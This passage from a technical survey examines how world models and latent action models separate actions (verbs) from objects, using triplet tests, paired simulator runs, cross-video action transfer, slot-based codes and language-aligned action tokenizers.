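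CITRIS-VAE's results on seven shapes show that a model can have a good R² matrix and still recombine some factors poorly. Its R² averaged 0.89 for matching factors and 0.10 for the strongest wrong match, close to WM3C's numbers on artificial data. But in its recombined pictures, the errors for the object's two rotation angles were 0.54 and 0.71, compared with 0.02 for the background colour. Lippe and colleagues measured R² on the encoder's output alone, whereas the triplet test also requires the decoder to draw a combination assembled from two sources.

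Unfamiliar objects caused a similar gap. Lippe and colleagues trained CITRIS-NF on five shapes and tested it on two others. R² for matching factors fell only from 0.98 to 0.94, but the triplet error rose from 0.09 to 0.23.

The *CITRIS Poster* also reports results for this test on Interventional Pong, a version of the video game in which outside interventions can move the ball, change its direction or override a paddle. The paddles follow the ball as the gripper follows the puck in the robot scene, and a model could easily confuse the two. The average triplet errors were 0.02 for CITRIS-NF and 0.03 for CITRIS-VAE, compared with 0.09 for iVAE* and 0.34 for SlowVAE.

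One of the factors in Pong is the ball's direction of movement, which is the closest thing to a verb in these tests. A single frame doesn't show this direction, so Lippe and colleagues added an image channel that contains the ball's velocity. A robot's camera image has no such channel for an action like "push", so a triplet test for verbs would need a reader that takes several decoded frames as input.

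Researchers still use Interventional Pong, though for other purposes. *JEPA-Anything* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 34.8 percent less error than a similar model in predicting what follows a single intervention. A model could make better predictions without separating the factors any better.

The reader can also miss errors. It reports only the factors on its list, so it cannot report a smear across the table or a second puck. It must give an answer for every factor, so if the gripper vanished from a decoded picture, as it did from WM3C's, a reader trained to report the gripper's position would still report one, perhaps a plausible one. Adding "no gripper" to the possible answers would fix this case, but only because someone has already seen this failure.

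Like a probe, a reader can infer the verb from the object, so a model that draws the wrong action could still score well. The factors in a reader's training images should therefore be sampled independently, as Lippe and colleagues did for the data on which they measured R². Like any test of decoded pictures, the triplet test also cannot detect a spare copy of a factor if the decoder does not use that copy.

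A method that scores well on rendered images may fail on real ones. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025) tested CITRIS on a physical system with known factors, and it did not learn to separate them. The paper suggests that the method has so many interacting parts that one failure, such as an encoder that misses a single factor, can spoil the rest. It also points out that Lippe and colleagues used triplet scores to choose between models during training, which requires the true factors and an extra data set. Models can't be chosen this way with ordinary robot videos alone, because they provide neither.

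### Running the same moment twice

Repainting a mug is easy, but an action is harder to change by itself because it changes everything that follows. *Do-JEPA* handles this by running the same moment twice. Resani and Shi (2026), in *Do-JEPA*, save the complete state of a simulator, including its random numbers, and run it forward once with an action a and once with a reference action, usually doing nothing. Everything else is identical, so any difference between the two runs is the effect of the action:

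Δz = z(after a) − z(after the reference action)

Suppose a puck is already sliding and would travel 2 centimetres without a push. If it travels 7 centimetres after a push, the push caused only 5 of them. An ordinary recording shows only the total, so finding the push's effect requires comparing runs with and without it.

Resani and Shi use the difference between the model's two predictions for training as well as testing. Their effect loss penalises the model when this difference is wrong. In models with a separate slot for each object, a support loss also trains the model on where the action enters. The correct slot is the one that changes in the first step, before the effect spreads.

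The first test used an artificial system of four objects arranged in a ring. An action strikes one object, and the effect passes around the ring. Three more slots hold nuisance variables that the action doesn't affect, but which are strongly correlated with it during training. The test data reverse this correlation. Some of the models have an entry mask that selects which slot receives the action, and a sparsity term pushes the mask toward selecting only one.

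| Training | Correct slot chosen | Prediction error (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse mask | 0% | 8.70 |
| Sparse mask and effect loss | 0% | 8.55 |
| Sparse mask, effect loss and support loss | 99.95% | 3.43 |
| No mask, with effect loss | Not applicable | 2.67 |

The sparse mask selected a single slot, as intended, but it was a nuisance slot every time. The effect loss didn't help because the model could send the action to the wrong slot and then pass its effect on to the right one. The problem was fixed only in the run with the support loss, but Resani and Shi also sharpened the mask in that run and did not test the two changes separately.

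The model with the lowest prediction error has no point where the action enters, so in practice as well as in theory, a model can predict accurately without separate components for actions and objects.

The timing of the changes also shows how an effect spreads. If the second object starts to move one step after the first, the first may have moved it. Training the model on this order raised its score for identifying the links in the ring from 0.624 to 0.975, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

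But the method depends on the frame rate. In a second artificial system, Resani and Shi let up to four stages of the spread happen between observations. The score for identifying direct links then fell from 0.999 to 0.337, while the prediction error hardly changed. If a gripper hits a puck and the puck hits a mug between two frames, the recording can't show whether the gripper or the puck moved the mug.

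Resani and Shi's experiments with images are more realistic, but they test less. Experiments on the models that learn from pixels end to end can show whether comparing two runs helps a model predict what an action causes, but not whether an action occupies its own component, because these models have one undivided latent state, without slots or a mask. As a control, Resani and Shi trained another model on the same images from both runs, but as ordinary examples without the effect loss.

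On Push-T, a block-pushing task, Resani and Shi started from an already trained model. The effect loss reduced the model's error in predicting the effects of actions by 28.4 percent relative to the control, and the model also got better at predicting what happened after the action it took. These errors are distances in each model's own latent space, so they are hard to compare between models. When Resani and Shi converted the predictions into movements of the block, the benefit depended on the actions in the data. The error was 13.5 percent lower for models trained and tested on natural sequences of actions, but a model trained on the constructed pairs did 3 percent worse on natural actions that moved the block.

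In CausalWorld, a robot finger pushes a block. When the block's mass and friction changed, models trained from scratch with the effect loss had about 20 percent less error in predicted effects than the control. Their predicted effects also depended about 66 percent less on irrelevant visual context. But their factual error, the error in predicting what happens after the action actually taken, was 51 to 53 percent higher.

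Training the model normally first and then fine-tuning it with the effect loss avoided the increase in factual error. Factual error changed by between −4 and +2 percent relative to a control with the same amount of fine-tuning, and the error in predicted effects was still 8 percent lower on familiar data and 13 percent lower under changed physics. So the two goals probably don't conflict in principle, although training for both from the start may improve one and worsen the other.

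A test built with a simulator can still give away its answers. In the first version of the CausalWorld benchmark, the way Resani and Shi drew the samples was enough to predict whether the block would move, with a score of 0.834 on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. They noticed this and rebuilt the benchmark, which lowered the score to 0.50.

An easier check changes the action only inside the model. *DWM* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) keeps the past fixed, gives the model several random actions, and measures how much its outputs vary. The model splits each prediction into a part that should not depend on the action, such as a block sliding downhill, and a remainder. On a tilted version of the pushing task, the first part varied only 0.2 percent as much as the whole prediction. However, training explicitly rewarded that part for staying the same, and it could do so while still being wrong about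 the slope. Comparing it with a simulated run in which the agent does nothing would show whether it is right.

In these experiments an action is a motor command or a short burst of them, whereas a verb such as "push" describes a whole movement. Paired runs could test a verb component too, if the experimenter replaced single commands with whole movements. Starting each run from the same saved Meta-World scene, the robot could push the puck along two different paths in two runs, and in a third pull it while keeping the gripper close to one of those paths for as long as possible. If c_verb holds the verb, its values in the two pushes should resemble each other more than either resembles its values in the pull. If it holds the gripper's position, its values in the pull should resemble those in the push with the nearby path.

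WM3C would have to receive the same word in all three runs. Otherwise, c_verb could pass the test by copying "push" or "pull" from its input. The mismatched word is an unfamiliar input, so the experimenter should repeat the test with each word.

These tests require a simulator that can return to exactly the same state. A real robot can put the puck back in roughly the same place, but friction, lighting and the arm's small errors will differ between attempts, so some of the measured difference will come from them instead of the action.

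## Moving an inferred action into another scene

A simulator can run the same moment twice with different actions, but a recorded video shows the outcome of only one. An experimenter with only videos can instead infer the action in one recording and apply it to the scene in another. If the model keeps actions separate from objects, the action should have the same effect on the objects in the new scene. Latent action models suit this test because the action is already a separate input to their predictions.

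### Inferring an action from two frames

A latent action model consists of two networks that train together. Let s_t be the model's representation of frame t. The inverse model g compares two successive frames and produces a code, the latent action z_t. The forward model f receives the earlier frame and the code, and predicts the later frame:

z_t = g( s_t, s_t+1 )

ŝ_t+1 = f( s_t, z_t )

Training reduces the difference between the predicted frame ŝ_t+1 and the real one, so it needs no record of the actions taken. If a video shows a hand pushing a puck, f already has the table, the hand and the puck from the earlier frame, but it lacks the movement, which the code can supply.

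However, g also receives the later frame, which f has to predict. If g set z_t = s_{t+1} and f returned the code unchanged, the loss would be zero, but the code would be a copy of the later scene and not a description of the push. Designers try to prevent this by limiting how much information fits into the code. They can penalise codes that aren't mostly zeros, add noise, or make g choose from a fixed list of codes. If the limit is too strict, the code can't describe the movement either, and f learns to predict without it.

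To transfer an action from video A to video B, the experimenter infers the code from A and gives it to the forward model with a frame from B:

transferred prediction = f( b_t, g( a_t, a_t+1 ) )

This swap edit tests the part of the model that predicts what happens next, whereas WM3C's edited pictures tested only the decoder. It is a harder test than blanking the code, which can show at most that the prediction depends on the code. A transfer succeeds only if the action keeps its effect and the new scene keeps its own objects. If the code is a copy of A's next frame, A's puck and table will replace what was in B. If f ignores the code, the prediction for B will be the same as it was before the edit.

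### A scene cut and a round trip

Most earlier latent action models learned from video games or robot recordings, where the same few bodies perform every action. In *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild*, Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) instead used a large collection of YouTube videos, which show many kinds of people and objects from many angles. Their models predict V-JEPA 2 features. V-JEPA 2 has no image decoder, so the researchers trained one to turn the predictions into pictures.

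They compared sparse, noisy and discrete codes, varying how strongly each was limited. They call a code high-capacity if the model predicts accurately when given the code inferred from the true next frame.

To test whether the codes contained the next frame, they joined the end of one video to the beginning of another. Almost nothing in the frame after the cut follows from the frame before it, so the model can predict it only if the code contains the new scene. A model that copied the next frame would be as accurate at the cut as anywhere else.

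They tested transfer with a round trip:

1. Infer the codes from video A.
2. Apply them to an unrelated video B and predict new frames.
3. Infer the codes again from those predicted frames.
4. Apply the new codes to A and compare the result with what really happened there.

The table gives the LPIPS errors on Kinetics, a collection of videos of human activities. LPIPS is a learned measure of how different two images look, where 0 means identical.

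| Code | Capacity | Without a cut | At a scene cut | With A's own codes | After the round trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | Low | 0.28 | 0.66 (×2.3) | 0.26 | 0.31 (×1.20) |
| Sparse | High | 0.20 | 0.50 (×2.4) | 0.19 | 0.24 (×1.30) |
| Noisy | Low | 0.33 | 0.69 (×2.1) | 0.30 | 0.34 (×1.13) |
| Noisy | High | 0.21 | 0.54 (×2.5) | 0.20 | 0.26 (×1.34) |
| Discrete | Low | 0.34 | 0.69 (×2.0) | 0.32 | 0.33 (×1.03) |
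| Discrete | High | 0.29 | 0.68 (×2.3) | 0.27 | 0.29 (×1.07) |

The error at least doubled at the cut in every model, so none of them copies the whole next frame. But the ratios don't reveal all the leakage. With sparse codes, the error at the cut fell from 0.66 to 0.50 as capacity increased, while the ratio hardly changed because the ordinary error fell too. The decoded pictures also showed more of the new scene at higher capacity, though in very poor quality.

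The test also can't rule out smaller leaks, because an entire unfamiliar scene is much harder to store than a puck in its new position. A code might store the puck's position and still be unable to store the new scene after a cut. When a man walked into view, models with sparse or noisy codes predicted a man but did not get the exact colour of his shirt right, which is evidence against much copying of this kind.

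The round trip multiplied the error by 1.03 to 1.34 on Kinetics and by 1.03 to 1.22 on a set of navigation videos. Discrete codes had the smallest increases on both, between 1.03 and 1.07. But they predicted only slightly better than a model with no latent actions, so losing the action information would have raised their error the least. When someone entered a room, the model with discrete codes predicted something like a moving blob. Sparse codes with high capacity had a lower error after the round trip (0.24) than discrete codes had before it (0.27 at best).

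A model that ignored its codes would make the same prediction with any code, so it would show no rise. Its error would also jump at a scene cut. It would therefore do well on both tests without transferring anything. A small rise is good evidence of transfer only if the code also makes the original predictions much better, and the sparse and noisy codes with high capacity meet that condition. Even for them, the size of the rise is hard to interpret, because the videos are paired at random and there is often no right answer for how one video's action would look in the other.

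### From a walking man to a ball

In one of Garrido and colleagues' examples, a man moves left in the source video and a ball flies through the air in the target video. When they applied the man's codes to the ball, it stopped its flight and moved left. They then inferred codes from the new video of the ball and applied them to the man, who moved left again. The result depended on how strictly they limited the codes' capacity. Under the strictest limit, the ball flew on, and under weaker limits it slowed down and eventually moved straight left. When the limits were weaker still, sometimes only the man's upper body moved after the motion was transferred to the ball and back.

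The codes are tied to places in the picture. When the target video contained two people, only the one nearest to the walking man's position in the source video started to move. Garrido and colleagues conclude that the codes describe movement at a place relative to the camera. Their training videos have no body in common, so the camera's view is the only frame of reference they all share.

They found the same dependence when they trained a small network to translate a robot arm's commands into latent actions. When the network received only the command, it learned to output a latent action for no movement, because the correct one depended on where the camera was. When it also received the scene, it worked well enough for planning. The best version's planned movements missed the goal by 0.10 metres, compared with 0.15 for a model trained on recorded commands and 0.05 for the best specialised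 model.

"Move left" is loosely a verb, and its code worked for both a man and a ball. But a verb like "push" doesn't depend on the camera's position. If someone films the same push from the opposite side of the table, left becomes right, so a camera-relative code changes while the verb stays the same. Different verbs can also produce the same movement. For example, a gripper can move a puck to the left by pushing it from the right or by pulling it from the left. A code tied to a place is closer to "whatever is here moves left" than to "push", so it would also miss a mug on the other side of the table.

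Some examples suggest that the codes hold a little more than this. When Garrido and colleagues transferred the action of a person entering a room into a scene where someone was already standing, low-capacity codes made both people move. But if the source video also contained a person standing still, the person already in the target scene stayed still too. The researchers take this as a sign that the model distinguishes people from the background.

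They also trained a model only on recordings of a robot arm and gave it a video of a person entering a room. The model predicted a robot arm entering instead. The code seems to have carried the information that something enters, while the forward model supplied the only moving object in its training data. This error is encouraging because it suggests that the code represents the action separately from the object.

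### Robot arms, human hands and cartoon animals

Three later studies moved latent actions between other kinds of scene. *CLAW* (Ayalew, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) swapped them between recordings of a robot arm. *LAPT-Scale* (Xiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) swapped them between first-person videos of people using their hands. *Action Transfer Across Character Body Plans in Latent-Action World Models* (Amarnath R, 2026) used animated characters with different bodies.

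| Study | Comparison | How success was judged | Failures or warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ayalew and colleagues | Source video against a rollout from a new starting frame | By eye, with maps of the motion in each frame | Impossible moves in a game; lighting changes treated as actions |
| Xiang and colleagues | Target prediction with its own code and with a donor's code, for three pairs | By eye | Possible failure when objects are hidden or the camera moves a lot |
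| Amarnath R | The right action against wrong actions from the same character | Prediction error on a real clip of the target doing the same action | Blurred bodies; traces of the source character's shape |

CLAW's robot swap is the test most similar to the puck scene. By the fourth frame, the gripper's movement closely matched the source video, while the objects moved differently, as they should in a new arrangement. A result like this would have strengthened the case for WM3C.

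But the gripper followed the source's path even though it started somewhere else. Ayalew and colleagues note that a code for absolute positions would produce the same result. If the code specifies where the gripper goes, it represents the gripper's path rather than a verb such as "push", and copying it into another scene could make the gripper miss a mug that stood in a different place.

One method reduces leakage through training instead of a strict limit on the code. Its forward model also has to predict the later frame from the code without the earlier frame. It can succeed only if the code contains part of the scene, so training changes the inverse model to make this prediction worse.

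They measured the remaining leakage in video games, where they had the true actions. They took eight moments with the same action, inferred a code from each, and applied it to the other seven. With M_own for the error in the code's own scene and M_other for the error in another scene,

leakage = ( M_other − M_own ) / ( M_other + M_own )

The leakage is 0.5 if the error is three times as large in the other scene, and close to 1 if the code is just a copy of the next frame. Since a model that ignores the code has a leakage of about 0, Ayalew and colleagues also measured how much accuracy the model loses when it receives a random code.

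Results from the survival game Crafter show why both numbers are necessary. An earlier model, AdaWorld, had a leakage of only 0.01, but using a random code lowered its accuracy by just 0.15 decibels, so it hardly used the code. CLAW had a leakage of 0.28 and a loss of 8.31 decibels. LAPO, whose codes depended heavily on the background in Xie and colleagues' tests, had a similar loss of 9.14 decibels but more leakage, at 0.42.

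Crafter also produced a clear failure. Ayalew and colleagues transferred the action of moving up into a scene where the tile above the player was water, which blocks movement in the game. The model replaced the water with sand and moved the player onto it, so the action kept its effect only because the scene changed.

A model trained only on videos has little chance to learn what a player tried to do. A blocked command produces no visible change, so the inverse model gives it almost the same code as doing nothing. In a sample from Crafter, about 22 percent of the nearly motionless moments came from commands other than "do nothing". The code therefore describes what happened, whereas the word "push" can also describe an attempt, as when someone pushes a heavy box that doesn't move. The codes also include changes that no player caused, such as nightfall.

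Xiang and colleagues trained their model on 23,300 hours of first-person video. In their three examples, the donor's code changed how hands and objects moved relative to the camera, while the layout of the target scene mostly stayed the same. They interpret the codes as information about how a scene changes. Three examples are too few to establish how often this works, and the paper reports no score for them. Applying several donors with different movements to the same target would also help. If each donor's movement appeared in the target, a general disturbance could hardly explain the result.

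The codes are useful for training robots. Xiang and colleagues first trained a policy to predict the codes for 5,000 hours of human video, then trained it on robot data. This raised its average success rate on three real tasks from 55 to 85 percent. But a policy could benefit even from codes that mix the movement of the hand with that of the object. Xiang and colleagues warn that the codes may not correspond to movements that a robot can control independently.

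### Comparing the right action with wrong ones

Amarnath R used much smaller models and simple 64-by-64-pixel animations, but the study has the best measure of transfer. Its main test uses 431 animations of animals and humans. To test whether a deer's jump transfers to a bear, the study compares the model's prediction with a real animation of the bear jumping.

The usual transfer gain compares the transferred action with simply repeating the earlier frame:

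G = ( E_copy − E_transfer ) / ( E_copy − E_own )

E_copy is the error from repeating the frame, E_transfer the error with the deer's jump, and E_own the error with the bear's own jump. A model that ignores its action makes the same prediction in both cases, so E_transfer equals E_own and G is 1, a perfect score. Amarnath R replaces the repeated frame with the deer's other actions, such as walking or falling:

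S = ( E_wrong − E_transfer ) / ( E_wrong − E_own )

Suppose the errors are 0.010 with the bear's own jump, 0.014 with the deer's jump, 0.020 with the deer's other actions and 0.030 for the repeated frame. Then G is 0.8 and S is 0.6. For a model that ignores its action, S is undefined because its numerator and denominator are both zero. Amarnath R makes the related point that, in Garrido and colleagues' round trip, recovering an action from the generated video doesn't show that the new body performed it properly.

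The study also includes a control with no learning, which slides the target character across the screen as far as the source character moved, without changing its pose. With a fixed camera, this control scored 0.71 when the target belonged to an animal family missing from training, while the five trained models scored between 0.35 and 0.79. Much of what looks like a transferred action can therefore be movement across the screen. The same control would also have made the ball in Garrido and colleagues' experiment move left.

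A camera that follows the character removes most of this movement. The best model then scored 0.46 for a new animal family and 0.20 for humans. Given a deer's jump, the models predicted a blurred bear instead of one leaving the ground, and they partly redrew a human as a four-legged shape. Some of the gap comes from timing, since one character may take off while the other is landing. When Amarnath R chose the best time shift with hindsight, the best model's score for transfer from a new animal family to humans rose from 0.20 to 0.28.

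Yet the codes did contain the kind of action, which a linear probe identified for unseen animal families with 66 to 86 percent accuracy (guessing gives 17 percent). The problem may lie partly in the forward model, which has to draw a body it has never drawn jumping. Results from a separate classifier support this. In animations that two of the models generated for unseen animals, it recognised the intended action about as often when the action came from another animal (52 and 45 percent) as when it came from the animal itself (49 and 41 percent), compared with 81 percent for real clips.

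A failed transfer can be hard to interpret. If a robot model can't push a mug with an action code inferred from a puck's motion, the code may also contain information about the puck, or the forward model may never have learned how mugs move. A probe can help distinguish these explanations, but it can't show that the forward model uses the information it finds.

Smaller codes transferred better. Without added noise, reducing the code from 128 numbers to 8 raised the score for new animal families from 0.11 to 0.34. It also made the source animal's family harder to read from the code, with a probe's accuracy falling from 95 to 57 percent. But a code can be too small, as with the ball that ignored the man's movement. The best size probably depends on how varied the actions are, and the YouTube videos contain far more kinds of action than the six classes of animation.

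### One code for each moving thing

All of these models use a single code for everything that changes between two frames. If four agents each have five possible actions, the code has to cover 625 combinations. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Latent Action World Models*, introduced FLAM, which divides the scene into slots and infers a separate code for each slot. For slot i,

z_t^i = g( all slots at t, s_t+1^i )

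ŝ_t+1^i = f( all slots at t, z_t^i )

The same two networks are used for every slot, so they need to learn only the five actions, not all 625 combinations. The model learns to divide the scene without slot labels while it learns to predict the next frame, which encourages it to group things by motion as well as appearance.

The benefit varied greatly between data sets. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy in decibels and gave every model the same total code size. In a small grid world with four agents, FLAM reached 56.5, compared with 24.0 for AdaWorld and 33.9 for Genie, which uses discrete codes. On real driving videos, FLAM reached 19.7, AdaWorld 18.1 and Genie 16.0. In the game Bigfish, FLAM was only half a decibel better than AdaWorld.

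To check whether each slot represents one agent, Wang and colleagues trained linear probes to predict each agent's properties, such as its position, from each slot. They summarised the results with three scores. Disentanglement is high if each slot contains information about only one agent. Completeness is high if all the information about an agent is in one slot. Informativeness measures how accurately the probes predict the agents' properties.

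| Model | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAM | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| SlotFormer | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| PlaySlot | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Random numbers | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

SlotFormer and PlaySlot first learn to separate objects, then learn to predict their movement. In the grid world, PlaySlot's predictions were as accurate as FLAM's, at 56.5 decibels, but its slots matched the agents less well. When Wang and colleagues changed FLAM so that g received every slot's next state and f received every slot's code, the predictions were also about as good as before, but several agents tended to end up in the same slot.

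These scores show that the slots separate agents from one another, but not that the codes separate an agent's actions from the agent itself. FLAM makes this easier to test because an experimenter can change one agent's code without changing the others. Wang and colleagues did this with randomly chosen codes and show the resulting frames.

In another experiment, FLAM had only three slots for four agents, two of which always made the same move. It put those two in one slot. That is a sensible way to group things by action, but a robot's gripper and the mug it is holding also move together. If the training videos showed little else, FLAM might treat them as a single thing.

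Pushing raises a different problem because FLAM predicts the puck's next state from the current state of every slot and the puck's code, but not from the gripper's code. If the gripper suddenly speeds up and drives the puck forward, the puck's code has to supply at least part of that movement. The push is then divided between two codes, and neither describes how the gripper affects the puck. An experimenter who transferred only the gripper's code to a scene with a mug might see the gripper move and the mug stay where it was, at least in the first predicted frame.

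## How much verb meaning survives training for reconstruction

An experimenter has to know what a verb component should contain to judge whether a transferred action is a verb. "Push" mostly describes what an arm does, while "open" describes what happens to a door. A code for "whatever is here moves left" is closer to some verbs than to others, and a model trained to reconstruct its input accurately may keep the meaning of only some verbs.

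### Manner and result

Linguists distinguish manner verbs, which specify how someone does something, from result verbs, which specify what changes. Levin and Rappaport Hovav (2008), in *Lexicalized Manner and Result Are in Complementary Distribution*, compare "wipe" with "clean". Someone can wipe a table and leave it dirty, so "wipe" doesn't imply a particular outcome. "Clean" implies that the object ends up cleaner but doesn't specify how, so someone can clean a dress by soaking it, pouring bleach over it or even saying "abracadabra".

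By this test, "push" is a manner verb, because a push can fail to move anything, while "fold" and "open" are result verbs. A component for "push" should mainly determine how the gripper moves and presses, whereas one for "fold" should mainly determine what the cloth looks like at the end, since the arm could fold it in many ways. WM3C's ten verbs include both types, so there is no single rule for which pixels should change when an experimenter edits its verb component.

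Levin and Rappaport Hovav also make the stronger claim that no verb specifies both manner and result in a single use. They argue that "cut", an apparent exception, usually specifies a result and only specifies a manner in phrases like "cut at the rope", which doesn't imply that the rope came apart. Linguists still dispute the claim. Namiki, in *What Makes the Exception to Manner/Result Complementarity*, discusses verbs for ways of killing as apparent counterexamples. A designer of world models needs only the distinction between manner and result.

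### Why "open" depends on its object

A door swings on a hinge, and a drawer slides. The robot's hand has to follow an arc for the door and a straight line for the drawer. The result is also different, because the door's angle changes but the drawer's position does:

effect of (open, door) = the hinge angle increases

effect of (open, drawer) = the drawer moves outward

A model can store "open" in its own component, but it needs information about the object to predict what opening does. Suppose an experimenter moves c_verb from a frame of a drawer into a frame of a door. If c_verb contains something as abstract as "give access to the inside", the transition model can predict that the door will swing, but if it contains a straight pull, the model will predict the wrong movement.

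*How Many Meanings Does a Word Have?* (Taylor, 1992) lists things that people open, including wine bottles, scissors, shirts and arms, each of which requires a different activity. Taylor observes that English speakers can easily mime opening a window or a book, but are puzzled when asked what it means to "open X" in general. In an example from the philosopher John Searle, someone told to open a door hasn't done so if they make cuts in it with a scalpel, as a surgeon would open a wound.

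Searle nevertheless thought that "open" has one meaning, and that we interpret it using background knowledge about doors and wounds. Taylor doubts this, partly because Searle never states what that meaning is and partly because languages group these activities differently. The Italian verb for "open", for example, also covers switching on a light.

A world model could use one code for "open" and rely on a transition model that has learned how doors and drawers open, or it could use a different code for each way of opening. In the second case, c_verb would necessarily contain information about the object, even if the model's predictions were perfect.

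A model may also learn to guess the verb from the object because this is easier. In *Why Can't I Open My Drawer?*, Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a network on videos of all 100 combinations of ten verbs and ten objects. It learned the objects much faster than the verbs, probably because a single frame is often enough to recognise an object but not a verb.

They then trained another network on videos in which each verb was strongly tied to one object. On new combinations, it recognised objects well but identified verbs less often than random guessing would. It had learned to predict the verb that usually went with the object, which is wrong when the combination is new. WM3C's training labels have a similar problem, since most objects in them appear with only one verb.

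### Verb information in movements and outcomes

*Lost in Reconstruction* (Li, Jangir and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a robot's movements reveal about the verb in its instruction. The analysis covers 17 verbs and 27,271 episodes from BridgeV2, a collection of recordings in which people remotely control a real robot arm and describe each task in their own words. Each recording contains seven numbers per time step: three for the hand's change of position, three for its rotation and one for whether the gripper is open or closed.

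They trained classifiers to predict the verb from three different inputs. One input was the motion, meaning the full sequence of these numbers. Another was the visual change, represented by features that an existing image network computed from the first and last frames. The third combined both. They estimated the information in each input as

Î(verb; input) = H(verb) − average of [ −log₂ p(correct verb | input) ]

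Here H(verb) is the uncertainty about the verb before seeing any input, and p is the probability the classifier gives the correct verb in episodes it was not trained on. A classifier that always gave the correct verb a probability of 1 would recover all the information about the verb.

The initial uncertainty was 2.717 bits. The classifiers recovered 1.260 bits from motion, 1.483 from the visual change and 1.542 from both. Motion therefore added 0.059 bits beyond the visual change, while the visual change added 0.282 bits beyond motion. Most of the information they recovered was available from either input alone.

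The table shows how many bits each of five verbs contributed to these totals. Each contribution depends on how common the verb is as well as how easy it is to recognise. Small mismatches come from rounding.

| Verb | Episodes | Motion | Visual change | Both | Added by motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move | 9,097 | 0.157 | 0.189 | 0.213 | +0.023 |
| Put | 8,683 | 0.134 | 0.143 | 0.161 | +0.018 |
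| Fold | 1,720 | 0.143 | 0.189 | 0.187 | −0.001 |
| Open | 632 | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.099 | −0.006 |
| Push | 119 | 0.011 | 0.008 | 0.014 | +0.005 |

Motion adds nothing measurable for "fold" and "open", as expected for result verbs. It adds little to the total for "push", but only because pushes are rare. Dividing by the verb's share of the episodes gives about 1.1 bits per push, compared with 0.07 bits per "move". For a typical push, adding the motion roughly doubles the probability that the classifier gives to the correct verb. This result is suggestive at best, because there are only 119 pushes.

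### How far to trust the estimate

A classifier may not use all the information in its input. If ε is the amount it misses, the estimate is the true information minus ε. Motion's contribution is a difference between two such estimates, so

estimated contribution = true contribution + ε_visual − ε_both

The estimate is too high if the visual classifier misses more than the combined one, and too low if it misses less. Li and colleagues gave all three classifiers the same design, but this doesn't guarantee that they miss the same amount.

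The negative number for "open" comes from this kind of error. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a paper on interpreting such scores, points out that with ideal predictors, extra information never lowers a probe's R². The same is true of each verb's bits here, so an ideal classifier would do at least as well on "open" when also given the motion. The error for "open" is as large as the whole contribution for "push", though it is only about a quarter of a bit per opening.

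The visual input shows the object as well as the change, so a classifier could recognise a cloth in the first frame and guess "fold" before anything happens. Li and colleagues do not report results for a classifier given only the first frame, so some of the 0.282 bits may reflect the objects rather than what happened to them.

The 0.059 bits may still be visible to a camera. The classifier saw only two frames, whereas a world model also sees the frames in between, which show much of the movement. The image network may also have missed details in the two frames, such as a closed gripper, leaving them available only from the motion.

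Classifier scores measure how much information a particular type of classifier can extract, which may be less than the total present. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Conditional probing* with an encrypted document, which contains the same information about its topic as the readable version but is far less useful to a simple classifier. Even an exact measurement of the total information would not show whether a model has a separate verb component, because an invertible recoding can mix the components without changing the amount of information.

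### Close in numbers, different in meaning

Li and colleagues used the same method to study robot policies that take an image and an instruction and output movements as a sequence of codes, much as a language model outputs words. A separate program, the tokenizer, converts movements into codes and back. Designers usually design it so that the recovered movement stays close to the original, as a reconstruction loss does for images.

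The study tested three types of tokenizer. One rounds each number in a movement to the nearest of a fixed set of values. Another, FAST, describes the movement as a mixture of frequencies and compresses the result. The third, a VQ-VAE, learns its own list of codes by reconstructing movements. The classifiers recovered 1.26 bits of verb information from the original movements. They recovered less from the codes of all three types, and the amount generally fell as compression increased.

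Any strong compression has to discard something. The problem is that a small numerical difference can be the one that distinguishes two verbs. Consider three invented movements, each lasting eight steps:

- In the slow push, the hand moves forward 1 centimetre per step with the gripper open.
- In the grasp, the hand moves in the same way but the gripper closes at the last step.
- In the fast push, the hand moves forward 1.5 centimetres per step with the gripper open.

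In this example, an open gripper is 0, a closed one is 1, and the distance between two movements is the sum of squared differences. The slow push and the grasp differ by 1 in a single number, so the distance between them is 1. The slow and fast pushes differ by 0.5 at each of eight steps, so the distance between them is 8 × 0.25 = 2. If the tokenizer has only two codes for these three movements, it gets the lowest error by giving the slow push and the grasp the same code, which preserves the difference in speed but loses the difference between pushing and grasping.

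Compression can also reverse a small difference between two movements. *ActionPiece* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) expresses the difference between two reconstructed movements as the original difference plus the difference between their errors. If one grasp should end 2 millimetres to the right of another, and the tokenizer moves each 1.5 millimetres toward the other, the first ends 1 millimetre to the left instead. Each reconstruction is off by only 1.5 millimetres, but the robot adjusts in the wrong direction.

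### Adding language to the training

Li and colleagues built a tokenizer called SALT to preserve more of the verb. It has the same design as their VQ-VAE, with one extra training term:

1. The tokenizer converts all the movements in an episode into codes.
2. A language model, whose own weights stay fixed, receives the vectors for these codes and has to produce the episode's instruction.
3. Its errors change the tokenizer, so that the codes contain more of what the instruction describes.

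After training the tokenizer, they discarded this language model and trained the robot policy in the usual way. They tested it on four simulated tasks, with 24 attempts each. SALT's policy succeeded in 71.9 percent of attempts, compared with 42.7 percent for the VQ-VAE and 31.2 percent for FAST. SALT reconstructed movements slightly less accurately than the VQ-VAE, with an error of 0.088 against 0.080, so the improvement did not come from more accurate reconstruction.

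SALT also learned some codes that match verbs closely. Flips accounted for 98% of one code's uses. Another code mostly represented turning, and the rest of its uses came from the instruction "lever vertical to front", which describes the same movement without the word "turn".

The comparison with the VQ-VAE is good evidence that the language term helped, because the two tokenizers otherwise had the same design, data and policy training. It is much weaker evidence that the policy succeeded because its codes preserved verbs. The policy never had to do different things to the same object depending on the verb. Three of the four tasks were to put an object somewhere, and the fourth was to stack two blocks, though "stack" is not one of the 17 verbs.

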